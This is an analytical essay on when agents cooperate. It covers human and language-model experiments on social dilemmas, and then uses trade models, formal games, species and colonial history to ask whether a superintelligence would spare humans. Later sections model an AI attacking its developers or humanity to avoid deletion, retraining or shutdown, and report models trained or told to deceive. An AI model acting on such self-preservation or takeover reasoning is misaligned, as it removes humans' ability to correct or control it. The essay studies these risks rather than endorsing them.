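In the prisoner's dilemma, players got 48 each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. High scorers and low scorers began by cooperating at similar rates. Over 45 minutes the rates gradually diverged, until the high scorers cooperated 80 to 90% of the time and the low scorers about 40%.

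Kindness alone doesn't explain why the high scorers cooperated more. Both groups gave similar answers about whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt good. When the experimenters cut the chance of another round to 50%, the high scorers cooperated about as little as the low scorers in all but one session.

Permanent retaliation could in principle still have sustained cooperation, since with these payoffs it needs a discount factor of only (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08. But cooperating had become riskier. Suppose every player either cooperates until the partner defects and then retaliates forever, or always defects. With a 50% chance of another round, a retaliator expects 96 points against another retaliator and 37 against a defector, while a defector expects 75 and 50. If *p* is the probability that the partner is a retaliator, it is better to be one when

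96*p* + 37(1 − *p*) > 75*p* + 50(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above about 0.38. With a 75% chance of another round, *p* only has to exceed about 0.16. A short game therefore demands much more trust, and being clever does not make a stranger more trustworthy.

High scorers were better at sticking to a plan. Low scorers more often defected just after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points immediately but lost them far more later. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. High scorers were, if anything, a little more consistent in punishing defectors.

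Ability made little or no difference in two other games. In the stag hunt, both groups soon learned to hunt stag. In the battle of the sexes, the players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome. Both groups learned to take turns, though the high scorers did so slightly sooner. Players have no reason to break the arrangement in either game, because anyone who does so loses points immediately. One version had a compromise that either player could gain by breaking, and the high scorers kept to it more often.

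*Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) found a similar pattern in a review of repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments at American universities from 1959 to 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every 100-point rise in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test. This is weaker evidence than the Warwick experiment, because universities with high scores also differ in other ways, such as how rich their students are.

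In Warwick's mixed sessions, high and low scorers ended up with similar earnings, so the high scorers don't seem to have exploited the others. But the players didn't know each other's scores. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because high scorers trusted low scorers less. In one version of the battle of the sexes, high scorers who had this information also tried to force the outcome they preferred. A superintelligence and the people it dealt with would also know which of them was more intelligent.

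### Reasoning models in games played once

The amount a language model reasons is much easier to vary than a person's intelligence. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared them with ordinary models from the same four developers in six games, each played 100 times.

In their public goods game, each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common pot. The pot doubles and everyone gets an equal share. A contributor gets back only 50 of its own 100 points, so each player does better by keeping them. But if all four contribute, each ends up with 200 points, compared with 100 if nobody does. The table shows how often the models cooperated in 100 attempts.

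| Models (ordinary, then reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 95, then 16 | 96, then 20 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, without and with thinking | 96, then 3 | 100, then 2 |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 3, then 0 | 23, then 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with thinking | 100, then 96 | 99, then 93 |

GPT-4o and o1 may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also varied how much GPT-4o reasoned. It contributed 96% of the time when asked to answer straight away, but only 33% of the time when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first.

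Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair, but by very different amounts. Claude's cooperation hardly changed, so thinking carefully about a dilemma doesn't have to lead to defection. DeepSeek's V3 mostly defected even without special reasoning.

The reasoning models may not have been doing worse. A player who cares only about its own points should keep them in a game played once, and some of the ordinary models' generosity may have come from not understanding the game. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) gives a reason to suspect this. It includes a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, all reasoning models, cooperated every time, but ordinary models did not. The reasoning models' choices also depended more on how their partner played.

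Newer models may no longer need a reasoning mode to choose the selfish option. Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points in four dilemmas, each played once. The five newer models, two of which did not use reasoning, nearly always defected, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers suspect that developers now train even ordinary models on text written by reasoning models.

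Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds. All-o1 groups averaged 740 points, and all-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by benefiting from their contributions, but the partners contributed less often as the game went on. In groups with two of each model, overall cooperation ended below 50%. The experimenters had not told the models that the game would repeat, so o1 had no clear reason at the start to expect retaliation.

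### Habit or calculation

Changing the incentives and seeing whether behaviour changes can help tell a habit from a calculation. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, did this in tournaments where language models played against standard strategies such as tit for tat. The payoffs were the same as the two farmers', so permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation when the chance of another round is at least 50%. The table gives the two models' cooperation rates.

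| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's cooperation rate fell from 77% to 2% once the games became too short to sustain cooperation, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever. Higher-scoring strategies multiplied after each phase of the tournament. In the shortest games, GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase, while Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. Each tournament ran only once, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but a drop as large as Gemini's is hard to attribute to luck.

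The last round of a game of known length is an even sharper test, because no later rounds remain in which players can reward or punish each other. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and told them how long each game would last. In ten-round dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 and never in round 10. People usually cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round.

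These two models played against fixed programs, including tit for tat. With the farmers' payoffs, the best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect, which earns 32 points. Cooperating throughout or defecting in both of the last two rounds earns 30. Gemini therefore played as a calculating player should against that opponent. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as a value in itself, but allows that it may just not be inclined to reason back from the last round. Claude wasn't generous to everyone, since it cooperated less than 5% of the time after an opponent defected.

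Affonso's other comparisons call for some caution because the strongest models played each combination of game and opponent only once, and the trial counts for the two halves of the study add up to about 6,000 more than the stated total.

Other results look more like habit than calculation. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues found that GPT-4 did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but never cooperated again after the other player defected once. In the battle of the sexes it failed to take turns, which both groups of Warwick students learned to do. It did better when the experimenters asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

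More memory doesn't necessarily help either, although Millidge lists it among the conditions for cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested how longer records of past play affected models without explicit reasoning. In a public goods game, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 100% of the time when it had no record and about 70% of the time when it had a record of 80 rounds. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated almost 100% of the time whatever record it was given, which makes it a very reliable partner but also one that anybody could exploit.

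### The chance to punish or make a contract

In one-shot games a selfish player has no reason to cooperate, so a game in which cooperation could benefit the player is a fairer test of reasoning. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and one that did not. Each group's contributions grew by 60% before its members shared them equally. In the group with punishments and rewards, each member could spend a token to give another member one token or take away three.

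Punishment should deter free-riding in that group. If all seven join, a member who contributes 20 tokens gets back only 20 × 1.6/7, or about 4.6, so keeping them saves 15.4. But if the other six each spend one token on punishing a free-rider, the free-rider loses 18.

The reasoning models mostly failed to take advantage of this. On average they contributed between 5.4 and 12.6 tokens, compared with 13.7 to 18.7 for the ordinary models and 18.3 for people in the earlier experiment that inspired this one. The reasoning model o1-mini joined the group with sanctions only 28% of the time. Its explanation was correct that contributing nothing was best for it in a group that couldn't punish anyone, but seems to have left out the benefits of choosing the other group. It earned 39.8 tokens a round, while GPT-4o earned 48.1.

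So o1-mini was selfish but not very good at pursuing its own interests. A more capable selfish player might have joined the group with sanctions and contributed. Two of the five reasoning set-ups ran only once, and the experimenters shuffled the players' labels each round so that nobody could build a reputation. To enforce cooperation, people handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model gave more rewards than punishments, even though a token of punishment changes the other player's payoff three times as much as a token of reward does.

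Tewolde and colleagues tested newer models with several ways of making cooperation worthwhile. In one, the same players met repeatedly. In another, they changed partners but could see each partner's past moves. In others, players could let a mediator decide for them, knowing its plan in advance, or agree on a contract with payments that depended on what each player did. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. In the table, 0% means that everyone earned what they would have if all had defected, and 100% means that everyone earned what they would have if all had cooperated.

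| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One-shot game | 7% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| New partners with visible records | 32% |
| New partners, with their past partners' records too | 23% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

The experimenters had told these models to care only about their own points, and most of the models explained their cooperation in terms of their own points. This is good evidence that language models can cooperate because of strategic incentives alone. In theory, all the arrangements can support full cooperation, so the large differences in cooperation between arrangements must come from how well the models used them.

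The models were weakest at using reputation. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. They did worse when given extra information about a partner's past partners, although a shared rule about who deserves help would depend on that information. The models also had trouble with the stag hunt, where GPT-5.2 regularly failed to hunt stag. Both groups of Warwick students handled that game easily.

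### Instructions, textbook games and tests

Some of the disagreement between experiments comes from differences in their prompts. Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their own points, so a model that defected was following its instructions. Li and Shirado gave models no goal and said that the best strategy was uncertain, so the choices in their experiment are better evidence of the models' dispositions.

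A change in instructions can also be mistaken for an effect of social conditions. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested whether repeated interaction and rivalry between groups produce more cooperation together than either does alone. They put copies of three small models into two teams of three. Phi-4 cooperated 21% of the time when everyone played everyone without teams, 13% when players met only rivals, and 43% when they met both teammates and rivals. Qwen3 showed a smaller rise, with rates of 22%, 23% and 32% in the same three conditions. The third model, Cogito, cooperated most when it met only rivals, and it also understood the game least.

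But the goal in the prompt differed between conditions. In the first, it was the highest personal score, while in the combined condition it was the highest personal and group scores. Cooperating with a teammate always raises the group's score. The pair earns 6 instead of 5 if the teammate cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if the teammate defects. The group goal therefore removed much of the dilemma between teammates, and most of the extra cooperation was between teammates. Cooperation with unidentified opponents also rose, but two of each player's five opponents were now on its own team.

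Another problem is that language models' training data includes a great deal of writing about the prisoner's dilemma. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that their models could not have relied on memory to choose their moves, since the matches ended at random and the mix of opponents was new. That rules out copying a list of moves, but the models could still have drawn on the standard lesson that cooperation makes sense only when the game is likely to continue, which would be enough to explain Gemini's results. Tonini and Galke called the options "action_a" and "action_b" to avoid such associations, but a model could still recognise the game from its payoffs.

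A model may also behave differently if it infers that it is being tested. Li and Shirado began their prompt by telling the model that it was taking part in a study. The model might then cooperate more than it would in ordinary use to make a good impression, or it might treat the game as an exam question and defect, which is the textbook answer. None of these designs separates such effects from the model's usual behaviour.

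### Models that read each other's code

Players who can read each other's code can reach a program equilibrium in which they cooperate even in a game played once. A 2013 tournament was an early attempt to put this into practice. Programs received their opponents' code, but analysing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026).

Language models are much better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 prisoner's dilemma strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names and comments removed, and 84% of the time when the experimenters also replaced the remaining meaningful names with gibberish.

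That accuracy would be enough to make honesty worthwhile in the earlier calculation about visible commitments. If partners spotted 88% of cheats and wrongly turned away 12% of honest agents, a cheat would average a payoff of 5 − 4 × 0.88 = 1.48 and an honest agent 3 − 2 × 0.12 = 2.76. But none of the 239 strategies was written to fool a language model, and cheats would have a strong incentive to do so.

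Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other over ten matches, and rewrite them after each match. Some copies had instructions to maximise their score without deceiving anyone, some to deceive where it helped, and some just to maximise their score. The programs made most use of their opponent's code in the first match. After that, the copies relied more on what had happened in earlier matches. In the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple strategies like tit for tat, which hardly need to read the opponent's code.

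The experimenters used the average scores to calculate which types would spread in a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest players was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a less familiar game, two players collect coins on a grid, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes their coin. The plain score-maximisers took over this game from any starting mixture. Readable code therefore did not guarantee cooperation, even between copies of the same model.

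### Training models to win an audience

All these experiments used models that developers had already trained. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users, and measured what else the training changed.

| Competition | Gain | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
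| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

Competition made the models lie more, even though nobody was trying to make them lie and the prompts told them to stay truthful. The percentages are increases relative to the models' earlier behavior, so they can make a rare fault sound common. If 1% of posts had contained disinformation before, an increase of 188.6% would bring that to about 2.9%.

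Competition had the opposite effect in experiments by Tewolde and colleagues. They calculated that if the higher-scoring models multiplied, the models would capture at least 99% of the possible gain under repeated play, mediators and contracts. In the one-shot games, their share would fall from 7% to 2%. Repeated players can retaliate against cheating, and contracts can penalize it. An audience that believes a lie doesn't punish the liar, so selection favors lying.

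### Extending the results to superintelligence

Whether cooperation rises or falls as language models become more capable depends on which models are compared, so the results don't show a single trend that could be extended to superintelligence. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Both companies' models became more capable over this period, but the developer's identity predicted cooperation better than reasoning ability did.

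The results with people don't extend far beyond human intelligence. The Warwick students differed in how reliably they followed a plan they could all understand. A superintelligence would presumably never forget its plan, so at some point more intelligence would stop helping in this way. Players in the standard prisoner's dilemma also have equal power to hurt each other. High scorers at Warwick had good reason to keep low scorers cooperating, because a low scorer's defection hurt them as much as anyone else's.

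## What trade models, other species and history say about unequal power

Thomas Hobbes built a political theory on people's roughly equal power to hurt one another. In *Leviathan* (1651) he argued that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining with others. Because this leaves nobody safe, everyone has a reason to accept common laws. But Hobbes wrote that a man with irresistible power would have had no reason not to rule everyone else as he saw fit.

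In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a rational species living among humans, so weak in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel its resentment. Hume thought people would have a duty of humanity to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not apply to them, and they could own nothing. He saw justice as a set of rules about property and promises that people keep because everyone benefits. The strong gain nothing from following such rules with those who cannot resist them.

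In Hume's case, the strategic incentive is gone and only kindness, an inherited disposition, remains, which may not be enough. Hume added that Europeans had imagined themselves to be in this position towards Native Americans, which "made us throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". Millidge's condition that agents have roughly equal power belongs to the same tradition.

### What a weaker partner can sell

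Hume's creatures cannot hurt anyone, but they might still be useful. The principle of comparative advantage gives economists reason to think that even someone who is worse at everything can find work. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies this principle to an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and needs somebody to maintain its computers.

Suppose the AI can repair a server rack in 6 minutes by steering a robot, but cannot search for primes while it does so. A human technician takes 30 minutes per rack, so an hour of the technician's work saves the AI 12 minutes. In return, the AI spends 4 minutes designing a vaccine that would take human researchers a week. The AI saves 8 minutes overall and the humans save nearly a week, even though the AI is faster at both jobs. The technician has a comparative advantage in repairs because an hour of human work could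 otherwise produce less of value than 12 minutes of the AI's.

But the technician also needs food, land and energy. If the resources that support an hour of the technician's work could run the AI for 5 more minutes, the AI does better by trading. If they could run it for 30 more minutes, it does better by taking them. A lower price wouldn't change this, because even free labour saves the AI only 12 minutes. Leaving aside losses from a fight, trade is better for the stronger side only while the weaker side's work is worth more to it than the resources that support that work.

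Salib and Goldstein argue that trade can become more valuable as the AI becomes more capable, because each minute it saves is worth more. They are right, but the same is true of each minute it could gain by seizing resources. If the AI also learns to repair a rack in 36 seconds, an hour of human work saves it only 72 seconds, so a much smaller amount of land or energy is enough to make seizure the better choice.

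Whether an AI would benefit from taking resources from humans depends on what it is short of. Humans don't need computer chips to survive, so an AI with plenty of energy but too few chips could gain little by starving them. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would want to take over the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". They suggest that a very capable AI might escape an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. However, chip factories also need energy, land and materials, so an AI that wanted ever more chips might come to want those as well.

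The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the same limit in a 2024 essay on why superintelligences would not spare Earth a little sunlight. Comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade, but not that the stronger party gains more by trading than by taking the other's land. Comparative advantage did not protect horses once people had cars and tractors, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

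Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing the planet. Yudkowsky replied that giving up little is not a reason to do it. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is $77, and a stranger who asks a billionaire for $77 probably won't get it.

In her 2023 essay "We don't trade with ants", Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, questioned another common comparison, which holds that a superintelligence would no more trade with humans than humans do with ants. Grace argued that ants could do many useful things for us, such as working in tiny spaces or keeping watch unnoticed, and that we don't trade with them mainly because we can't explain what we want or agree on a price. Hobbes similarly thought that nobody could make a covenant with animals because they don't understand speech.

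AI systems and humans can already talk to each other, so Grace's obstacle wouldn't apply. It would still be unclear whether human work was worth the resources needed to sustain the workers, since humans need farmland, while an ant might work for crumbs.

### Trading instead of attacking

Even when both sides would gain from trade, each needs some assurance that the other won't attack. Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which AI systems are property. A company that owns an AI with unwanted goals has good reason to delete or retrain it, and the AI has good reason to stop the company. In their game, "attack" means anything that permanently prevents the other side from pursuing its goals. Humans' payoffs are listed first.

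| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects humans to delete it.

A right not to be deleted might help, but not reliably. Suppose humans respect that right but otherwise make the AI work for them. The AI will obey only if it gets more than the 1,000 it expects from fighting. Humans will prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they keep more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is only 3,999. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since every improvement in its treatment would leave humans with less.

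Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce a contract to exchange computing time for a vaccine. If each such trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get by attacking.

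This calculation ignores discounting. With a discount factor of δ per trade, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is above 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. A less patient agent would attack no matter how many trades lay ahead, so Salib and Goldstein are not quite right that discounting would generally just increase the number of trades required. With one trade a day, an agent would have to value next year at at least about 80 per cent of this year to keep the peace. With thousands of trades a day, almost any agent would be patient enough. Peace therefore depends on how much trade there is compared with how much there is to seize, and contract rights help mainly by making more trade possible.

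The trades must also have no known end. If both sides knew when robots would make human work worthless, the AI would have a reason to attack then, and humans would have a reason to attack earlier, just as a declining state may fight before its rival grows stronger.

Nor do the new rights rule out war, because mutual attack is still an equilibrium. Let *V* be the value of a long future of trade and *p* the probability that the other side will trade. A side that offers to trade gets *pV* on average, since it gets nothing if the other attacks. A side that attacks gets 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Trading is better when

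*p* > 1,000/(*V* − 4,000).

If *V* is 5,001, each side must be 99.9 per cent sure that the other will keep the peace. If *V* is 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting the rights could itself help by showing the AI that humans understand how much they would gain from peace.

But owning property would make the AI more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would withhold rights to self-improvement, unsupervised copying and privacy, and would let the AI keep its other rights only as long as it did not build up its ability to harm people. Human courts would have to enforce those conditions against an AI that might be growing more powerful than they are.

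The game gives both sides the same prospects in a fight, so it applies best to AI systems that humans could still hurt. Salib and Goldstein call these "moderate-power" systems and think the category is very wide. An AI would have nothing to fear only if it could win quickly and with few losses, before humans could destroy the things it wanted. Humans could prepare to destroy them automatically, much as Russia's "Dead Hand" system could reportedly launch nuclear weapons after the country's leaders were dead. This would let a weak side make its resentment felt, but an accident or a false alarm could be disastrous.

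### A company or a state in place of humanity

The first AI capable of such a contest would deal with particular people, not with all of humanity, so one extension of the game replaces humanity with the company that built the AI. At first the AI depends on the company for computers and maintenance, so it gets only 1,500 by attacking a peaceful company and 4,000 by cooperating. Later it can find other hosts and partners, and a successful attack is worth 5,000, while cooperation is still worth 4,000. The AI now does better by attacking, whatever the company does. The company foresees this and attacks too.

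The modeller chose all these numbers, so they are not predictions, but they show how an AI's good behaviour in its first years could depend on a need that later disappears.

In another version, the player is a state that has built the AI into its armed forces and economy. Each side gets 3,500 if both cooperate. The state gets 1,500 by attacking a peaceful AI, because the attack wrecks systems the state relies on. The AI gets 1,800 by attacking a peaceful state, because its data centres soon break down without people to maintain them. If both attack, the state gets 1,000 and the AI 700. A state that cooperates but is attacked gets 400, and an AI in the same position gets 200. With these payoffs, each side does better on average by cooperating if the other is at least 23 per cent likely to cooperate.

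A state could try to prolong this dependence by designing data centres that need human workers, or computers that run only with several people's approval. But its rivals would be under pressure to use robots if robots were cheaper. The AI might also recruit people to do the work, or make a deal with another state. Having several human players gives an AI more possible allies as well as enemies.

### What an AI would lose by taking over

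A different model leaves trade out and asks only when an AI would gain by freeing itself from human control. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, published in January 2026, the AI earns 1 in every period it is running, and humans shut it down with probability *p* per period. If it never resists, its expected total is

1/(1 − δ(1 − *p*)).

If it takes over at once, it pays a cost *C*, misses the first period's reward and is safe from then on, for a total of

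δ/(1 − δ) − *C*.

The paper proves that in this model peace can be stable only if taking over would leave the AI worse off. If δ is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent per period, staying under control is worth about 50 and taking over is worth 99 − *C*, where *C* is what the AI loses by attacking. The AI therefore attacks unless *C* is at least about 49 periods' worth of reward. A less patient AI, with δ at 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk of shutdown, would attack only if *C* were below about 3.7. If humans never shut the AI down, staying under control is worth 100 when δ is 0.99, and the AI has no reason to attack even if *C* is zero.

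The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *w*, and that the AI loses nothing if it succeeds but is shut down if it fails. With δ at 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown, the AI attacks if *w* is above about 51 per cent. If humans cut the risk of shutdown to 0.1 per cent, it attacks only if *w* is above about 92 per cent. Humans could make themselves safer by becoming harder to defeat or by reducing the risk of shutdown for an AI that hasn't attacked.

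But the AI in this model gains nothing from what humans own. If a successful takeover also doubled the AI's reward in every later period, the AI would attack whenever its chance of success was above about 51 per cent, even if humans never shut it down. So leaving a stronger AI running does not protect humans much if it wants what they own.

The paper conjectures that one AI with something to gain from a takeover could draw all the others into a conflict, but it proves nothing about cases with several AI systems or several human groups.

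### How species treat one another

A more hopeful argument is that species with very different interests and abilities share the planet, and few of them set out to destroy or enslave the rest. Most of their dealings settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves catch rodents more easily when the monkeys are around. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops. Swimmers avoid jellyfish because that is easier than wiping them out, and people hardly think about plankton.

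According to this argument, a superintelligence should not change the pattern. Greater ability would make it easier to destroy humans, but also easier to avoid them or work with them. Without some further reason to expect destruction, we should base our expectations on the record of other species.

Some of these examples fit the trade models well. Salib and Goldstein mention small cleaner fish that feed on debris inside the mouths of predators. The predator could swallow its cleaner, but a clean mouth is worth more to it than one small meal.

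A simple count of extinctions understates people's effect on other species. In 2019 the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, which advises governments, reported that people had driven at least 680 vertebrate species to extinction since 1500, about 1 per cent of known vertebrates. It also estimated that about a million of the world's roughly eight million animal and plant species were at risk of extinction, and that people had significantly altered three-quarters of the land surface.

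Counting every pair of species gives too much weight to those that want nothing from each other. We can learn little from plankton in the open ocean about what happens when a stronger species wants a weaker one's home. New Zealand's nine species of moa, large flightless birds, are a more informative example. Polynesian settlers arrived around 1300, hunted the birds and burned much of their forest, and within about two centuries the moa were extinct. The settlers didn't need to be hostile to moa to do this, which suggests that a stronger species' indifference is safe for a weaker one only if the weaker one is not in the way.

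Greater ability also changes how much a powerful agent could get from the resources it leaves alone. A hectare of forest is worth more to someone with a tractor than to someone with a digging stick, so people have cleared more forest as their tools have improved. Greater ability can also reduce how much land people need, and higher crop yields have allowed forests to return in parts of Europe. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the agent ever has enough, and a superintelligence that wanted as many paperclips as possible would always want more resources.

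A relationship that benefits two species can still be bad for individual animals. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated in 2018 that livestock make up 60 per cent of all mammals by weight, humans 36 per cent and wild mammals only 4 per cent. Cattle and pigs have done very well as species because people find them useful, but each animal's life goes only as well as its usefulness requires. Industrial farms kill most chickens raised for meat at around six weeks old. A superintelligence that kept humans for their work might likewise have no reason to keep them free or happy.

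### Treaties between unequal peoples

Animals can't negotiate, so the history of human conquest is a better test of whether negotiating with a stronger party helps. European traders in North America long depended on Native American trappers for furs. The traders valued the trappers' skill more than the land, so they had reason to keep the peace, whereas farmers and miners wanted the land itself.

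The Lakota's dealings with the United States show how a treaty can fail when the conditions that produced it change. In the 1860s the Lakota and their allies fought the army so effectively that it agreed to abandon its forts along the Bozeman Trail. The treaty of 1868 reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux, a group of nations that includes the Lakota. In 1874 an army expedition reported gold there. Miners rushed in, war followed, and Congress took the land in 1877 after threatening to cut off the Sioux's food rations. The treaty failed once the land was worth more and the Sioux were less able to defend it.

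In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the Sioux compensation. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back. The treaty eventually bound the stronger side a little, but through that side's own courts and principles.

It also matters who bears the burden of violence. In a 1994 study of relations between Native Americans and settlers, the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argued that settlers mostly bought land when they had to do their own fighting. Battles became more common once a standing army fought for them at taxpayers' expense. Salib and Goldstein see a similar problem with AI, because a company that deletes an unwanted system gets all the benefit while everyone shares the risk that the system will fight back.

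They also describe how the Inquisition in Portugal confiscated the property of rich merchants of Jewish descent, virtually drove out the country's commercial class and frightened off foreign traders. Portugal as a whole was much worse off, but the inquisitors gained and the king could do little to stop them. A weaker group can be very useful to a country and still be in danger from some of the people in it.

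There is evidence that trade promotes peace, but most of it comes from groups that could hurt each other. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded. In an experiment, researchers gave some Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, and those Israelis became more likely to vote for peace. In one review, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite.

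Some very weak states have survived next to strong ones. Germany occupied Luxembourg in both world wars, and Luxembourg recovered its independence each time because other powerful countries defeated Germany. Humans might likewise be safer among several rival superintelligences than under one, but only if at least one of the rivals had a reason to care whether humans kept what they had.

### Which comparison fits?

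None of these comparisons fits a superintelligence exactly. Other species show what happens when a powerful agent cannot make agreements with weaker ones, or never tries. A superintelligence could make agreements with humans, which gives us one advantage over ants and moa. The history of conquest shows that this advantage is not enough. Native American nations could bargain, sign treaties, buy guns and find allies, and they still lost most of their land.

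The gap in ability between a superintelligence and humans might be far wider than any between human societies. Europeans and Native Americans could learn to use each other's tools, and both needed much the same food and land. But humans would begin with all the property and power stations. Developers also design AI systems, train them on human writing and try to make them care about people. No conquered people had that kind of influence over its conquerors, and neither did moa over the first settlers of New Zealand.

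Trade between modern states is the most comforting comparison, and it may describe a period in which humans and AI systems still need each other. It fits less well as human work loses its value and humans lose the power to resist. The settlers and the moa then become the closer comparison, unless the AI has a reason to hold back that does not depend on whether humans can help or harm it. It is therefore hard to justify estimating humanity's chance of survival by counting how many species or societies have lived in peace.

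### Respect without advantage

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith considers what such a reason might be. Clippy is a nickname for the AI that wants only paperclips. An agent that wanted only to maximize total pleasure would be much like it, because it could also find a better use for the atoms in human bodies. Replacing paperclips with a more appealing goal is therefore not enough to make an agent safe to live with.

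Niceness, as Carlsmith uses the word, involves giving some weight to other agents' preferences for their own sake. If they don't want to die, that is a reason not to kill them, whether or not they can retaliate. Their preferences are also a reason to help them when helping takes little effort. This resembles the gentle treatment that Hume thought people owed his powerless creatures, but Carlsmith thinks niceness also includes respect for boundaries, such as other people's bodies, homes and property, which Hume thought the creatures could not claim.

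Carlsmith illustrates this with a group of people who love paperclips. They obey the law, treat their neighbours kindly and fill their garages with boxes of paperclips. Most of us would find this hobby strange but leave them alone. Wanting different things from us does not make them enemies. We would have reason to treat an AI as an enemy if it broke into people's homes to turn their possessions into paperclips.

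Carlsmith examines a view of AI risk on which a boundary holds only if hard power or ethics supports it. He accepts that many practical benefits of tolerance come from allowing agents of comparable power to avoid conflict. He also thinks there may be an important period in which humans and AI systems have comparable power, at least as far as either can tell. Offering AI systems a fair share of the future during that time might give them a reason to cooperate. After that period, humans would have to rely on what the AI systems cared about.

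The AI would therefore have to care about the people who already exist. If it valued satisfied preferences in general, it could satisfy more of them by replacing humans with creatures that were easier to please. A small amount of concern for existing people might not help either. When the paperclip-maker and the staple-maker added up their weighted goals, their successor made no staples. Humans could fare as badly if their wishes were one small item in a sum. They would be safer if the AI treated their lives and homes as things it must not take, even to produce much more of something else.

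The AI would also need to judge where the boundaries lie and when to cross them. Carlsmith thinks that preventing torture or genocide can justify crossing a boundary otherwise worth respecting. An AI that cared about all weaker creatures might therefore decide to protect farm animals from humans. People can also care about weaker creatures and still treat them badly. Many who dislike cruelty to animals will pay very little to prevent it, so humans would need an AI to care about them more than most people care about chickens.

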